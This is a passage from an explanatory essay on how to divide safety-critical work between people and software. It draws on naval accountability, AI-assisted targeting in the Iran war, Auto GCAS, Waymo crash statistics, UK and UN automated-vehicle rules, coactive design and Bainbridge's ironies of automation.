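This could happen under the Royal Navy's arrangements. Spayne and colleagues explain that some specialists certify that equipment is safe to operate, others train people to operate it safely, and the ship's commanding officer is in charge of the equipment and people together. More senior officers, called duty holders, approve the larger risks to life. In an emergency, a commanding officer may break the rules for good reason but remains accountable for doing so. If software on a ship sealed a burning compartment, the commanding officer could be held accountable for deaths that he or she neither ordered nor had time to prevent. The people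 who selected the software's training data would have had more influence on the outcome, yet the bodies that train sailors are not equipped to check such data.

Spayne and colleagues therefore propose certifying that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", and expect that some systems will never qualify. Certification would help show whether the software can be trusted with its authority, but someone must still be accountable for what it does.

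There are two ways to close the gap. The software could propose sealing the compartment and wait for the chief engineer's decision, if the fire leaves enough time, or the navy could place responsibility on whoever set the software's priorities and approved it for use at sea. Billings wanted authority to stay with the operator, as in the first solution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition permits the second, because the answerable person may be a designer or a senior officer.

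The official whom NOTUS quoted said that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That is fair to operators who have the five things that command needs. Operators who lack any of them are blamed without being given any more control. This position also leaves out the company that built the software.

### Approval at high speed, and the school in Minab

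Rapid targeting severely tests the command view. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Nobody has publicly established why. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what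 part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

Amodei's statement and the reports of over-reliance could both be true. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, because planners may have picked many of the targets long before the war and many teams can work at once. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had nearly half an hour for each target.

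If outdated intelligence was the cause, extra time might not have helped. An approver who checks a proposed target against the same old file that the software used will find that they match. A recent photograph, or a call to someone who knew the town, might have changed the decision. If officers instead ignored warnings, then someone had useful information but either lacked the authority to stop the strike or could not get the information to a person with that authority.

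Approval rates also cannot show how carefully a person reviews the software's proposals. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of its proposals, only one point less than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. A better test is to insert known errors into exercises, much as American airports show training images to baggage screeners, and count how many the reviewer rejects. The exercises should run at the pace of real operations, since a reviewer who catches most errors at ten proposals an hour may catch few at a hundred.

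Weapons policy may not cover the software that reviewers rely on. Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, and a program that recommends targets for people to approve is not obviously one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software-run kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it) should itself be treated as a weapon system. The directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces would then apply to the recommendations as well as to the missile.

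### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an accident in a highly automated system can end up taking the blame for it, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. The valve's light on the control panel went out because it showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. The operators believed the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the early blame fell on them.

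Elish's objection applies even if a company adds a human approver in good faith and investigators later find that this person could, in theory, have said no. The harm can also go beyond unfair blame, because a regulator who counts the approver as a safeguard may accept software that would otherwise have needed more work.

Defenders of the command view can reply that the operators at Three Mile Island never had real command, since the panel misled them about the valve's position, the fact they most needed. An accurate indicator would have given them a much better chance. On this reading, Elish's argument supports improving human command rather than removing it. The reply is convincing for Three Mile Island, where coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours, so lack of time was not the main obstacle.

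The argument is less convincing when no redesign can supply enough time. A warship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The commander can still decide in advance whether the system may fire, at what, in which area and for how long, which is the kind of judgement described in War on the Rocks. The commander has time to think about that decision and can fairly answer for it, but has to make it before seeing the situations in which the software will fire. That gives up much of the advantage Ramos claims for people, which is their ability to make sense of a scene that nobody foresaw.

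## Third view: let software carry safety with no person as fallback

A warship with seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for its commander's approval. People who hold the software-fallback view generalize from cases like this that software must be able to make a system safe on its own whenever a person might not respond in time. They are concerned with the moments after something has gone wrong, when a person who has had little to do may be asleep, out of practice or looking at a phone. They can hold this view without thinking that software drives or navigates better than people overall.

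### Why leave the person out

The simplest reason not to rely on a person as fallback is that people take over slowly. In experiments that Hawkins and colleagues cite, drivers taking over from an autonomous car needed around 35 seconds to steer it steadily. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers can brake sooner than that, but the software can also do this without them.

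Extra time does not help if the driver has stopped paying attention and misses the request. This makes the driver's contribution hard to estimate, and the car's safety depends heavily on it. Suppose the software meets a situation it cannot handle once in 10,000 hours. If the driver rescues the car 99 times in 100, a dangerous event follows once in a million hours. If the driver manages it only half the time, the same software leads to a dangerous event once in 20,000 hours, which is fifty times as often.

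A developer who cannot show how often drivers will take over in time to prevent a crash has not shown that the car is safe. Supporters of the software-fallback view therefore want a safety case that holds even if the driver never intervenes. The car may keep its steering wheel, and a driver may well prevent a crash, but the developer cannot rely on the driver to do so.

Leaving the person out also moves responsibility towards the engineers. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) point out in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* that an operator can normally reduce risk on the spot. Without an operator, design decisions bear more directly on safety in operation. They imagine a car whose software learned road signs from a database of more than 100,000 images, some mislabelled. The car fails to recognise a stop sign from a certain angle. The people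 who compiled the database never expected anyone to use it for driving, so the engineers who chose it may deserve more of the blame.

### How software reaches a safe stop

To reach a minimal risk condition by itself, a car has to detect the problem, reduce its speed or capability, choose a stopping place, stop, and report what it has done.

The problem may be a fault, such as a dead sensor, or the edge of the operating domain. Edges can be hard to recognise. An agricultural robot built to work in rain but not snow may meet sleet, and there is no precise moment at which sleet becomes snow. One solution that Hawkins and colleagues describe is to use a proxy. A car that cannot directly measure whether rain is too heavy for it can treat its wipers switching to rapid as the limit, provided that they switch in lighter rain than the heaviest it can handle. Another solution is to leave a margin.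 A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts up to 20, might set its limit at 12, because its readings may be late or inaccurate. The drone may also need to treat itself as outside its domain for a minimum time after crossing the limit, or it will switch back and forth with every gust. These precautions make the machine stop more often than it strictly needs to.

None of it helps when the software does not detect a problem. Nothing triggers a safe stop when a car wrongly calculates that it is blocking a school bus, as Waymo's cars did in autumn 2025.

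When the software detects a problem, the system doesn't always have to stop immediately. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that designers define reduced operating domains, narrower sets of operating conditions that apply while something is wrong. In their example, a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail limits itself to a low speed and uses only its short-range sensors to carry its passengers to a safe place.

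The speed limit works because a slower shuttle can stop within the distance it can still see. Suppose the short-range sensors reach 20 metres, and the shuttle takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. From 50 kilometres an hour it needs about 39 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle first detected at 20 metres. From 30 kilometres an hour it needs about 16 metres.

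A reduced domain can also apply to a stationary machine. If an insulin pump in intensive care loses its link to the patient's records, Hawkins and colleagues suggest preventing it from changing the dose rate until the link returns or a health professional acts. A fixed rate is safe only for a while, because the patient's need for insulin changes, so this pump still depends on somebody coming. They also describe a car that enters emergency roadworks. It could slow down and keep driving itself, or keep its speed and hand everything except lane keeping to the driver. A designer who can't count on the driver has to make the car slow down and keep driving itself.

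Choosing where to stop involves a similar compromise. Guidance proposed for new UN rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists the car's own lane, the hard shoulder, a place off the motorway and the nearest parking space as possible stopping places. The later ones are generally safer, but the car has to drive further with a fault to reach them. A car that is losing its brakes may have to stop in its lane, while one that has lost a single camera can probably drive on to a parking space.

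Other machines need different end points. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no satellite navigation and the radio signal can fail. If the signal fails, the drone has to retrace its path and land by itself. Dropping to the floor might be quicker, but a collision in a mine could, at worst, start a fire or an explosion.

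A car with no driver needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own power supply, because the equipment that performs the stop has to keep working despite whatever went wrong. The car normally ends its stop with the parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing. It then reports where it is, because somebody may have to collect the passengers or move the car.

### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

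Fighter pilots have had a software fallback for more than a decade. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious from the force of a turn. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 lives this way between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

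The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in September 2014, continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the software pulled up now. It compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and gives control back to the pilot. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, though Defence Blog notes that there is an override.

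The designers' main difficulty was nuisance activations, meaning pull-ups the pilot did not need. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting their attacks. The designers therefore put avoiding harm and not hindering the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. The software waits until after an alert pilot would have pulled up. In its first save, during a steep strafing attack, it acted "at the very last possible second", a programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

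A later save shows why the design cannot depend on the pilot's attention. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet. Fighter Sweep reports that Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. It adds that a fighter can fall from that height to the ground in about 15 seconds, and that most pilots who black out are incapacitated for far longer. Even a loud warning might not have woken him in time.

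Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, covering 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of the deaths from flying into the ground, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. Both organisations helped to develop the system, so they may favour it, but it is hard to dispute a save in which the software pulled the aircraft out of a dive while the pilot was unconscious. The evidence on nuisance activations is weaker. Fighter Sweep's writer interviewed a number of F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system, which suggests that it does not often interfere.

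Auto GCAS has an easier job than a driverless car. The ground stays where the map shows it, one manoeuvre is nearly always right, and the sky above is usually empty. The pilot also flies the aircraft before and after the recovery. The case is strong evidence that software should be the fallback for one fast, well-defined hazard, but it offers little guidance for driving on a city street, where braking, swerving and staying put can each be wrong.

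### What the driverless crash figures measure

The largest body of evidence from city streets comes from driverless taxis. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury. The comparison includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

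With this method, researchers count past crashes and divide them by miles driven. An earlier Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and took its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. It divided crashes into 11 types and found 96 per cent fewer injury collisions between vehicles at junctions than in the human benchmark. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of reductions reasonably compatible with the data, was 87 to 99 per cent.

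Waymo's data hub publishes such intervals for its newer crash rates too. Readers can also estimate the uncertainty roughly from the counts. The hub lists 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or 87 fewer, which implies about 94 expected crashes and 7 actual ones. A long-run average from about 3 to 14 could plausibly produce 7 by chance, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 97 per cent, provided that the human benchmark is accurate.

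Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but an outside analysis reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68 per cent lower for Waymo. The researchers had to estimate which of Waymo's crashes were serious enough for a police report, because companies must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't.

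Driverless taxis can therefore operate with far fewer injuries than human-driven cars, without anyone at the wheel to take over. The figures don't show how safe the software would be alone, because they measure it together with the remote staff who respond to its requests for help. They also don't show that adding an attentive driver would make the cars less safe. They count only crashes, so they leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus or block a street without hitting anything.

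### Cars with and without a responsible person

British law now separates these two kinds of vehicle. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some self-driving cars will have a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, explains that this person can claim immunity from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised feature is engaged. The company that obtained the authorisation, such as the manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead. The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take control. The immunity generally ends when that period does, but the car must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

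A vehicle without a user-in-charge may travel empty or carry only passengers or freight, and it must have a licensed operator. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the law firm CMS, the operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during journeys. That could include sending someone to recover a stopped car, but the car must be designed so that nobody has to take the controls within seconds.

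Most of this scheme is not operating yet. The Act became law on 20 May 2024. Full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles, should come in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The rules on permits for automated passenger services have been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

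The UN's forum for vehicle rules draws a similar line. In June 2026 it approved two parallel texts on automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other, Regulation No. 185, would let countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of that notice.

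*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, summarizes the UN's fallback rules. Some features may ask a person to resume control, but the car must first check that the person is ready. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. Other features must work with no fallback person at all. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International, which defines the six driving levels, proposed a clarification so that nobody would read the rules as more lenient for features without a fallback person. SAE wrote that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules.

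China has a comparable rule for level 3 cars. If the driver fails to take over, the car must reach a minimal risk condition itself and be able to change lanes on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

So even regulators who accept a person as fallback have adopted the core of this view, because they no longer let manufacturers rely on that person completely. But their rules leave much of the detail open. The UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation. A regulator therefore has to judge whether a particular stopping strategy is good enough.

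### When stopping is the danger

The main objection to the software-fallback view is that a stopped car can be dangerous to others. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers treat stopping as safe because it lowers the car's risk of a collision, and that they assume everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in the North Beach district of San Francisco and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. Other stopped cars have delayed emergency crews.

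The North Beach case exposes a weakness in driverless fleets. Ten cars that share the same software or radio network can all become unable to drive at the same moment, which rarely happens to ten human drivers. A safety case that covers only one stopped car on an otherwise normal street will leave out this risk.

Tandon and colleagues gathered their cases from news reports, court papers and public hearings, and they acknowledge that inconsistent reporting makes it hard to get a complete picture. Their list cannot show how often stopping causes harm or how many crashes it prevents. In four of the 11 incidents they tabulate, the problem was that the vehicle moved. In one, it drove away from police officers. In another, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a car run by the company Cruise dragged her when it tried to pull out of traffic after the collision. Staying still would have been safer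 for her, so requiring cars always to clear the lane would be as crude as requiring them always to stop at once.

The objection refutes the assumption that a stationary car is safe. It does much less to refute the argument for software as fallback, because a car whose driver fails to take over will also end up stationary, perhaps in a worse place. Hawkins and colleagues make the related point that a car's occupants and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who design the car decide whether it is acceptable. An engineer who minimises risk only for the occupants ignores the risk to people stuck behind the car.

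A car with a suitable reduced operating domain can creep to a side street instead of stopping in its lane. Developers can also reduce the number of stops by giving cars better information, such as advance notice of closures so the cars can avoid them. The US transport department's Work Zone Data Exchange, for instance, publishes lane closures and detours in a form that software can read, although only some areas take part.

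Tandon and colleagues also want cars to follow instructions from people with authority over the road. In one study they cite, software recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but the conditions were controlled and the set of gestures was limited. An error rate of about 1 in 30 is too high for a car that acts on every gesture without checking, so they propose that the software estimate what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to make it.

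A driverless lorry that obeys a police diversion off a motorway may end up on a route outside its operating domain and then have to move to a minimal risk condition, as California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) recognises. If it stops on the diversion, it blocks the road that other traffic is using to get round the incident.

Regulators could push designers towards better stopping places by collecting data on the bad ones. The UN rules require manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE observed in *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules, that the text does not require a report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place. On that reading, manufacturers would not have to report cars that stopped across junctions.

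## Fourth view: design the joint work instead of dividing it

The comparative, command and software-fallback views differ on who should make a safety-critical decision, but in all three the designer assigns it to a person or to software. People who hold the joint-work view think this is a mistake, because automating one function changes the work people do around it. The designer therefore has to treat the person and the software as one system, they say, and design the interaction between them.

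### The substitution objection

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Sidney Dekker are the best-known defenders of this view. They reject the assumption, which critics call the substitution myth, that a machine can replace a person at one function without changing anything else. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which descend from the Fitts list. Automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer who compares a nurse with a pump is rating the nurse at a job that the pump will change. Hollnagel (2023) lists "decomposition and substitution" beside the idea that human capabilities stay constant, which the designer assumes when rating the nurse.

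Hollnagel and Woods use the term joint cognitive system for people and machines that perform a function together. How well they perform it depends on how they interact, so measuring each alone is not enough to determine it. The work also keeps changing after the machine is installed, according to SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide for aviation designers. People adapt their habits to the machine, and engineers may then have to modify it in response.

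Substitution can work, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. The F-16's automatic pull-up replaces the pilot for a few seconds and seems to leave the rest of the job mostly unchanged. But the system also waits long enough for an alert pilot to act first, and a designer who thought only about the software would have had no reason to make it wait.

### A robot picks up a hose

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe what happened when their team automated part of a task in a 2013 robotics contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

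Before automation, an operator moved the robot's hand to the hose, checked the grip on a screen and commanded the lift. The team then recorded a successful attempt as a script, a fixed sequence of movements, and played it back. The script moved the hand, but the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose. The operator could have seen this, but the script went straight to the lift without leaving time to look. The operator's remaining job was to start the script, find out that it had failed, and begin again.

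After many failures, the team made the script run one step at a time and displayed each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now spot a bad grip, but could correct it only by abandoning the script and recording another. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

During the contest the team ran about 50 scripts over five attempts at the hose task, and half the scripts needed no intervention. In each attempt the operator paused the scripts nine times on average to check progress, and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. The team had kept a laborious way of moving the arm one joint at a time. The operator used an easier method for 99 per cent of arm commands, but three of the five attempts would have failed without joint-by-joint control.

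A designer using the comparative method could have listed "check the grip" as a separate function and correctly given it to the operator. But somebody also had to make the script pause and provide a side view, because the robot's hand hid the hose from its own camera.

Johnson's team placed first among the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The teams differed in many ways besides their approach to teamwork, so the ranking is weak evidence for the method. The simulated hose task also allowed retries, so an operator could do well by recovering from eight failed scripts. A robot that fails to grip a patient may not get another try.

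### Observing, predicting and directing

Johnson and colleagues call their method coactive design. It requires the person and the machine each to have enough of three properties:

- Observability: each can perceive the relevant parts of the other's state, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, through a command, a suggestion or a warning.

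The operator's screen in the hose task provided all three. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one in a 3D model of the scene. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly slid out of place. The operator then dragged it back, which also corrected the robot's estimate. The operator made 34 such adjustments over the five attempts. A preview of the arm turned red if the robot could not reach the chosen position, so the operator knew the command would fail before giving it.

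Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so designers have to work out which information and controls the task needs. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. The robot could steer round obstacles but could not always determine whether it could drive over one. In those cases, it sent a remote person a picture and a yes-or-no question. For this to work, the robot has to send the question before it drives on, the person has to be able to see the obstacle, and the answer has to change what the robot does. Johnson and colleagues call Fong's design "clearly a sufficient solution".

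Waymo's question about the school bus in Austin had almost the same form, and the agent answered it wrongly. Meeting these three requirements ensures that a person's answer can reach the software and take effect, but the designer still doesn't know how often the answer will be right.

### A table for moving a patient

Coactive designers use an interdependence table to record who can help whom. They break the task into steps and note what each step demands. They then rate how well each party could perform the step and how much the other could help. The original method uses colours for the ratings, but the table below uses words. It covers an imagined robot that works with a nurse to lift hospital patients from bed to chair.

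| Step | Robot performs | Nurse helps | Nurse performs | Robot helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free the patient's tubes | Cannot | Essential | Can | Cannot help |
| Place the lifting arms | Not always reliably | Improves reliability | Not always reliably | Improves reliability |
| Lift the patient's weight | Can | Cannot help | Only in part | Essential |
| Notice pain or a caught tube | Only in part | Essential | Not always reliably | Improves reliability |

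Johnson and colleagues call a dependency hard when the help is essential and soft when it only makes the work more reliable or efficient. In a soft dependency, for example, the robot's force sensors might register a pull on a tube before the nurse sees it. The designer can choose whether to support soft dependencies, and Johnson and colleagues think good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle them.

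The last two rows lead to the first interface requirement. The robot has to do the lifting, but only the nurse can fully judge whether the lift is hurting the patient. The nurse must therefore be able to stop the lift at once without looking away from the patient, which rules out a stop button on a screen behind the nurse. When the lift stops, the robot must hold the patient securely in place.

This requirement also limits the robot's speed. Suppose a tube has 15 centimetres of slack, the nurse takes 3 seconds to notice it tightening and press stop, and the robot takes another half second to halt. At 5 centimetres a second, the patient could rise as much as 17.5 centimetres, which would pull the tube tight. Slowing the robot to 4 centimetres a second would limit the rise to at most 14 centimetres, which is within the slack.

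The second requirement comes from the top row, because the robot cannot find the tubes. Before taking any weight, it must display its planned path and wait for the nurse to confirm that the tubes are free along all of it. The hospital can test both requirements with nurses and a volunteer or dummy in the bed.

Meeting a requirement can create a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate and then needs a way to direct it. The lifting robot now depends on the nurse to stay and watch. If the nurse has to run to another bed during a lift, the robot needs a safe default, such as lowering the patient back onto the bed. The designer then has to return to the table and check who would notice a caught tube on the way down.

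### Letting the division change

A designer can also let the division change during operation, as with the assembly robot that took on more tasks when its human partner slowed down. Engineers call this adaptive allocation or adaptive automation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, lists high workload and poor performance among the conditions that can trigger a change. The review found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped operators notice failures and recover from them. Designers and regulators have little guidance on building or reviewing such systems.

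Every change of allocation is a handover that can go wrong. Suppose an air traffic controller normally transfers each aircraft leaving the sector to the next sector's controller. Software takes over these transfers when the controller has more than 12 aircraft and returns them when the number drops to 12. If traffic hovers around 12, the job may change hands every few minutes. An aircraft could reach the boundary just after the software has returned the job, while the controller still believes the software has it.

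Two thresholds would help, with the software taking over at 14 aircraft and handing back at 10. It could also complete any transfer it had begun. But the controller still has to learn about each change, and the software takes over just when the controller is busiest. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette that crew members use with one another. A considerate colleague would wait for a gap in the radio traffic before mentioning the change, unless it was urgent.

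Johnson and colleagues worked on adaptive systems for years before proposing coactive design. They concluded that the main difficulty is knowing what to adjust and when, because changing one function can affect the whole system in ways that are hard to predict.

### What 22 projects left out

Developers rarely study the wider work, if a set of British-funded research projects is typical. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a University of York programme on making autonomous systems safe. Seven were about health and social care, four about cars and three about ships. The other eight covered manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, farming and quarrying. The reviewers noted where each team had considered the people and organisation around the technology, and where doing so might have helped.

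Only one team used a method for understanding the wider work system. This team, which was adapting software for the Welsh ambulance service after a pilot in Copenhagen, used interviews and observation to study the people, their tasks and tools, the organisation, and the physical and external surroundings. A minority of teams included people as well as technology in their safety analysis. More teams consulted users, manufacturers or regulators. One team called its work human-centred because its software predicted how drivers would take over from a car. Preston and colleagues disagree with the label because the project was not based on an understanding of the wider system.

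The missing analysis could matter in intensive care, where Preston and colleagues warn that autonomous technology may take nurses away from the bedside. A nurse who comes to change a dose also sees the patient's colour and hears their breathing. If a self-adjusting pump makes the visit unnecessary, the ward loses these checks, which no list of the pump's functions would have included. Preston and colleagues also warn that hazards can go unnoticed when nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring the technology.

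The review shows that most teams did not do this kind of analysis, but not that any of them missed a hazard as a result. Preston and colleagues say only that a team working on fruit-picking robots could have missed some, because it was unclear whether the team had considered the full system. Their count of one also looks strict, since their table describes a medication project as having studied the clinical system rather than the technology. Still, Habli co-wrote an earlier edition of York's safety manual for autonomous systems, so the criticism comes partly from someone who knows technology-led assurance well.

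### Who can specify and test a fluid division?

A regulator has to approve something definite. If the person and the software could each perform any of five functions, there are 32 ways to divide the work, and 160 possible changes that move a single function from one to the other. Testing each change 100 times would take 16,000 trials, without varying the weather or the operator. Investigators would also have to establish who had which function at the moment of an accident. Britain's immunity for a user-in-charge, for example, works only if it is clear when the car was driving itself.

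A designer can make testing manageable by permitting three or four divisions instead of 32 and recording every change, but the result begins to resemble a short scale of automation levels, the kind of scheme many supporters of joint design want to leave behind. The SafeTeam Consortium adds that coactive design needs a formal task analysis, which can be prohibitively expensive. The analysis can also go out of date, because organisations tend to give people new duties once technology frees some of their time.

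Researchers argued over the value of levels in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The engineer David Kaber opened the exchange by defending scales like Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, but he wanted a fuller account of how each level affects a person's performance, workload and awareness. According to his later summary, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), Mica Endsley also found levels useful, but treated them as one variable in a broader model that includes the interface. Christopher Miller accepted that sorting systems into levels can bring out some causes of good and bad performance, but objected that it loses details designers need. Neelam Naikar argued that levels describe who does each task, while a flexible team depends on who is able to do it.

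The harshest reply came from Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Supporters of levels had relied on a 2014 analysis that combined 18 experiments and found consistent effects of automation on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of those experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four showed no consistent pattern. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, the operators' awareness of the situation improved as more of the procedure was automated. This result undermines the usual prediction from levels. It also counts against critics of automation who expect it to leave operators less aware.

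Practitioners had mixed experiences too. Several airlines first defined automation as a simple set of ordered levels, but gave this up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, however, has based its standard vocabulary on them.

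Kaber conceded that predictions based on levels had been imprecise and unreliable, and that models of teamwork and trust had a place. In 2019 he recommended using levels for the early concept stage and coactive design for detailed design and testing. On the other side, Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that levels might predict performance well in simple work, and warned that a theory built only on teamwork or trust would also be too narrow. Sheridan, who helped invent the ten levels, doubted that allocation could ever become a science. He expected it to continue to depend mostly on experience, art, and trial and error, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

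Kaber's division of labour is sensible. A level is a convenient way to state roughly what a system will do, and a regulator can attach a rule to it, but it is a poor guide to whether a nurse will see a caught tube in time. Levels also do not settle who is responsible for outcomes, a criticism Kaber himself noted.

Which of the four views suits a particular system depends mostly on facts. The comparative view works if measuring a person and software separately predicts how they will perform together. Supporters of joint design deny that it does. Keeping a person in command, or as the fallback, is realistic only if people monitoring software can notice a problem, take over in time, and know who has control during a handover. Otherwise the software has to make the system safe alone. It then matters whether a remote helper's answers prevent more errors than they cause, and whether bystanders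 will behave as the design assumes. Joint design is most promising if teams can find harmful interactions before the system goes into use. Any developer who relies on a person for safety needs to know how often that person will fail.

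## Can a person watch software and take over in time?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people worse at noticing when it fails and at taking over. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, but the argument applies just as well to cars.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers who automate a plant often regard its operator as unreliable, yet they still depend on that operator to take over when the automation fails. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly from one level to another with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. This skill fades without use, and an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice again. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators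 usually have to take over after something has already gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over immediately has very little information to act on.

Watching a display for long periods is also difficult. Bainbridge claimed that nobody can keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments. Mackworth found a less dramatic decline. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the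 rate barely rose after that. Attention at that level is still a poor basis for a safety requirement.

An alarm can automate some of the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, even an attentive operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that this judgment also takes expertise, because unskilled operators would not know what to look for.

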